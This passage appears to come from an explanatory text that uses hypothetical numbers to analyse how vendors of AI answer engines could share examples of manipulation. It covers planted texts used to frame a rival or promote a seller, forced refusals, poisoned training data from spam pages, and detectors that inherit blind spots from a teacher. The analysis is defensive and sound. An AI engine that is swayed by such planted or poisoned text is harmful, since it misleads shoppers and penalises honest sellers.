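A hypothetical case shows what vendors could gain by sharing examples of manipulation. Each of four vendors can collect 1,000 examples, and a rare trick accounts for one in every 1,000.

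| What the vendors learn from | Chance that a given vendor has no example of the trick | Chance that no vendor has one |
|---|---|---|
| The same 1,000 examples | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 separate examples each | 37% | 1.8% |
| All 4,000 separate examples, pooled | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Pooling separate collections is the best option here. It makes each vendor much less likely to overlook the trick, and the vendors as a group are no more likely to overlook it than before. The danger is in every vendor relying on one small collection. But manipulators don't choose tricks at random, and they can look for one that the pool lacks. If there are 100 equally rare tricks, the chance that the pool lacks at least one is about 84%.

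Vendors that train their detectors on labels from another vendor's detector are copying that detector and may learn to miss whatever it misses, as the digit classifiers seem to have picked up weaknesses from their teacher. Vendors can reduce this risk by pooling examples that people have checked and by each training a detector of its own design on them.

A pool can also spread bad data. In the earlier retraining example, Birch's 1,000 spam pages gave the phrase "titanium burrs" a weight of 1.61, which counted against honest pages. If four similar vendors pooled their data, the weight would fall to about 0.53, because there would be more genuine spam to outweigh Birch's pages, but all four engines would count the phrase against honest pages. If all four vendors had flagged Birch's pages and nobody removed the duplicates, the weight would be 1.61 at all four.

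### When several vendors penalize the same seller

Having several vendors helps against forced refusals, since a shopper can ask another engine when one refuses to answer. It does little against framing, because Birch can write one text so blatant that every detector catches it. Alder then loses some sales at each vendor that penalizes it.

In the earlier framing example, a penalty of 9 gave Birch, the framer, an average payoff of 1.40. With four vendors that each control a quarter of the market and impose a penalty of 2.25, Birch still averages 1.40 if each vendor catches the text and wrongly blames Alder as often as the single operator did. Each vendor that discounts the text instead of penalizing Alder lowers Birch's payoff by about 0.51. The last column of the table assumes that one subtle text works for self-promotion at all four vendors and that each catches it half the time.

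| Vendors that discount | Combined penalty | Payoff from framing a rival | Payoff from promoting oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 6.75 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 0.38 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 | −0.14 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.65 | 4.50 |

At least three of the four vendors have to discount before framing stops benefiting the framer. A single vendor can't stop framing alone, but it can remove its own share of the framer's gain without waiting for the others. The drawback, as with a single operator, is that discounting increases the gain from self-promotion.

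Different detectors can reduce that drawback by letting vendors deter self-promotion with smaller penalties, which also reduce the incentive for framing. If a self-promoter needs a separate subtle text for each vendor, at a cost of 0.9 each, a combined penalty of 2.8 is enough to deter self-promotion. Framing isn't worthwhile at that penalty either, even though a single blatant text still costs only 0.5.

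The effect on Alder also depends on whether vendors make the same mistakes about who is to blame. If they always reach the same verdict, Alder has a 76% chance of a penalty at all four vendors and a 24% chance of none. If they judge independently, the chance of a penalty at all four falls to 33%, but the chance of at least one rises to 99.7%. Birch's average payoff is the same in both cases, but Alder is more likely to keep some of its sales when vendors judge independently, which may decide whether it stays in business.

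Vendors would lose this benefit if they shared their verdicts. If all four penalized any seller that one of them had blamed, Birch would need to mislead only one vendor, and its average payoff would rise to about 2.2. A vendor can still warn the others by sending them the planted text without naming the party it blames.
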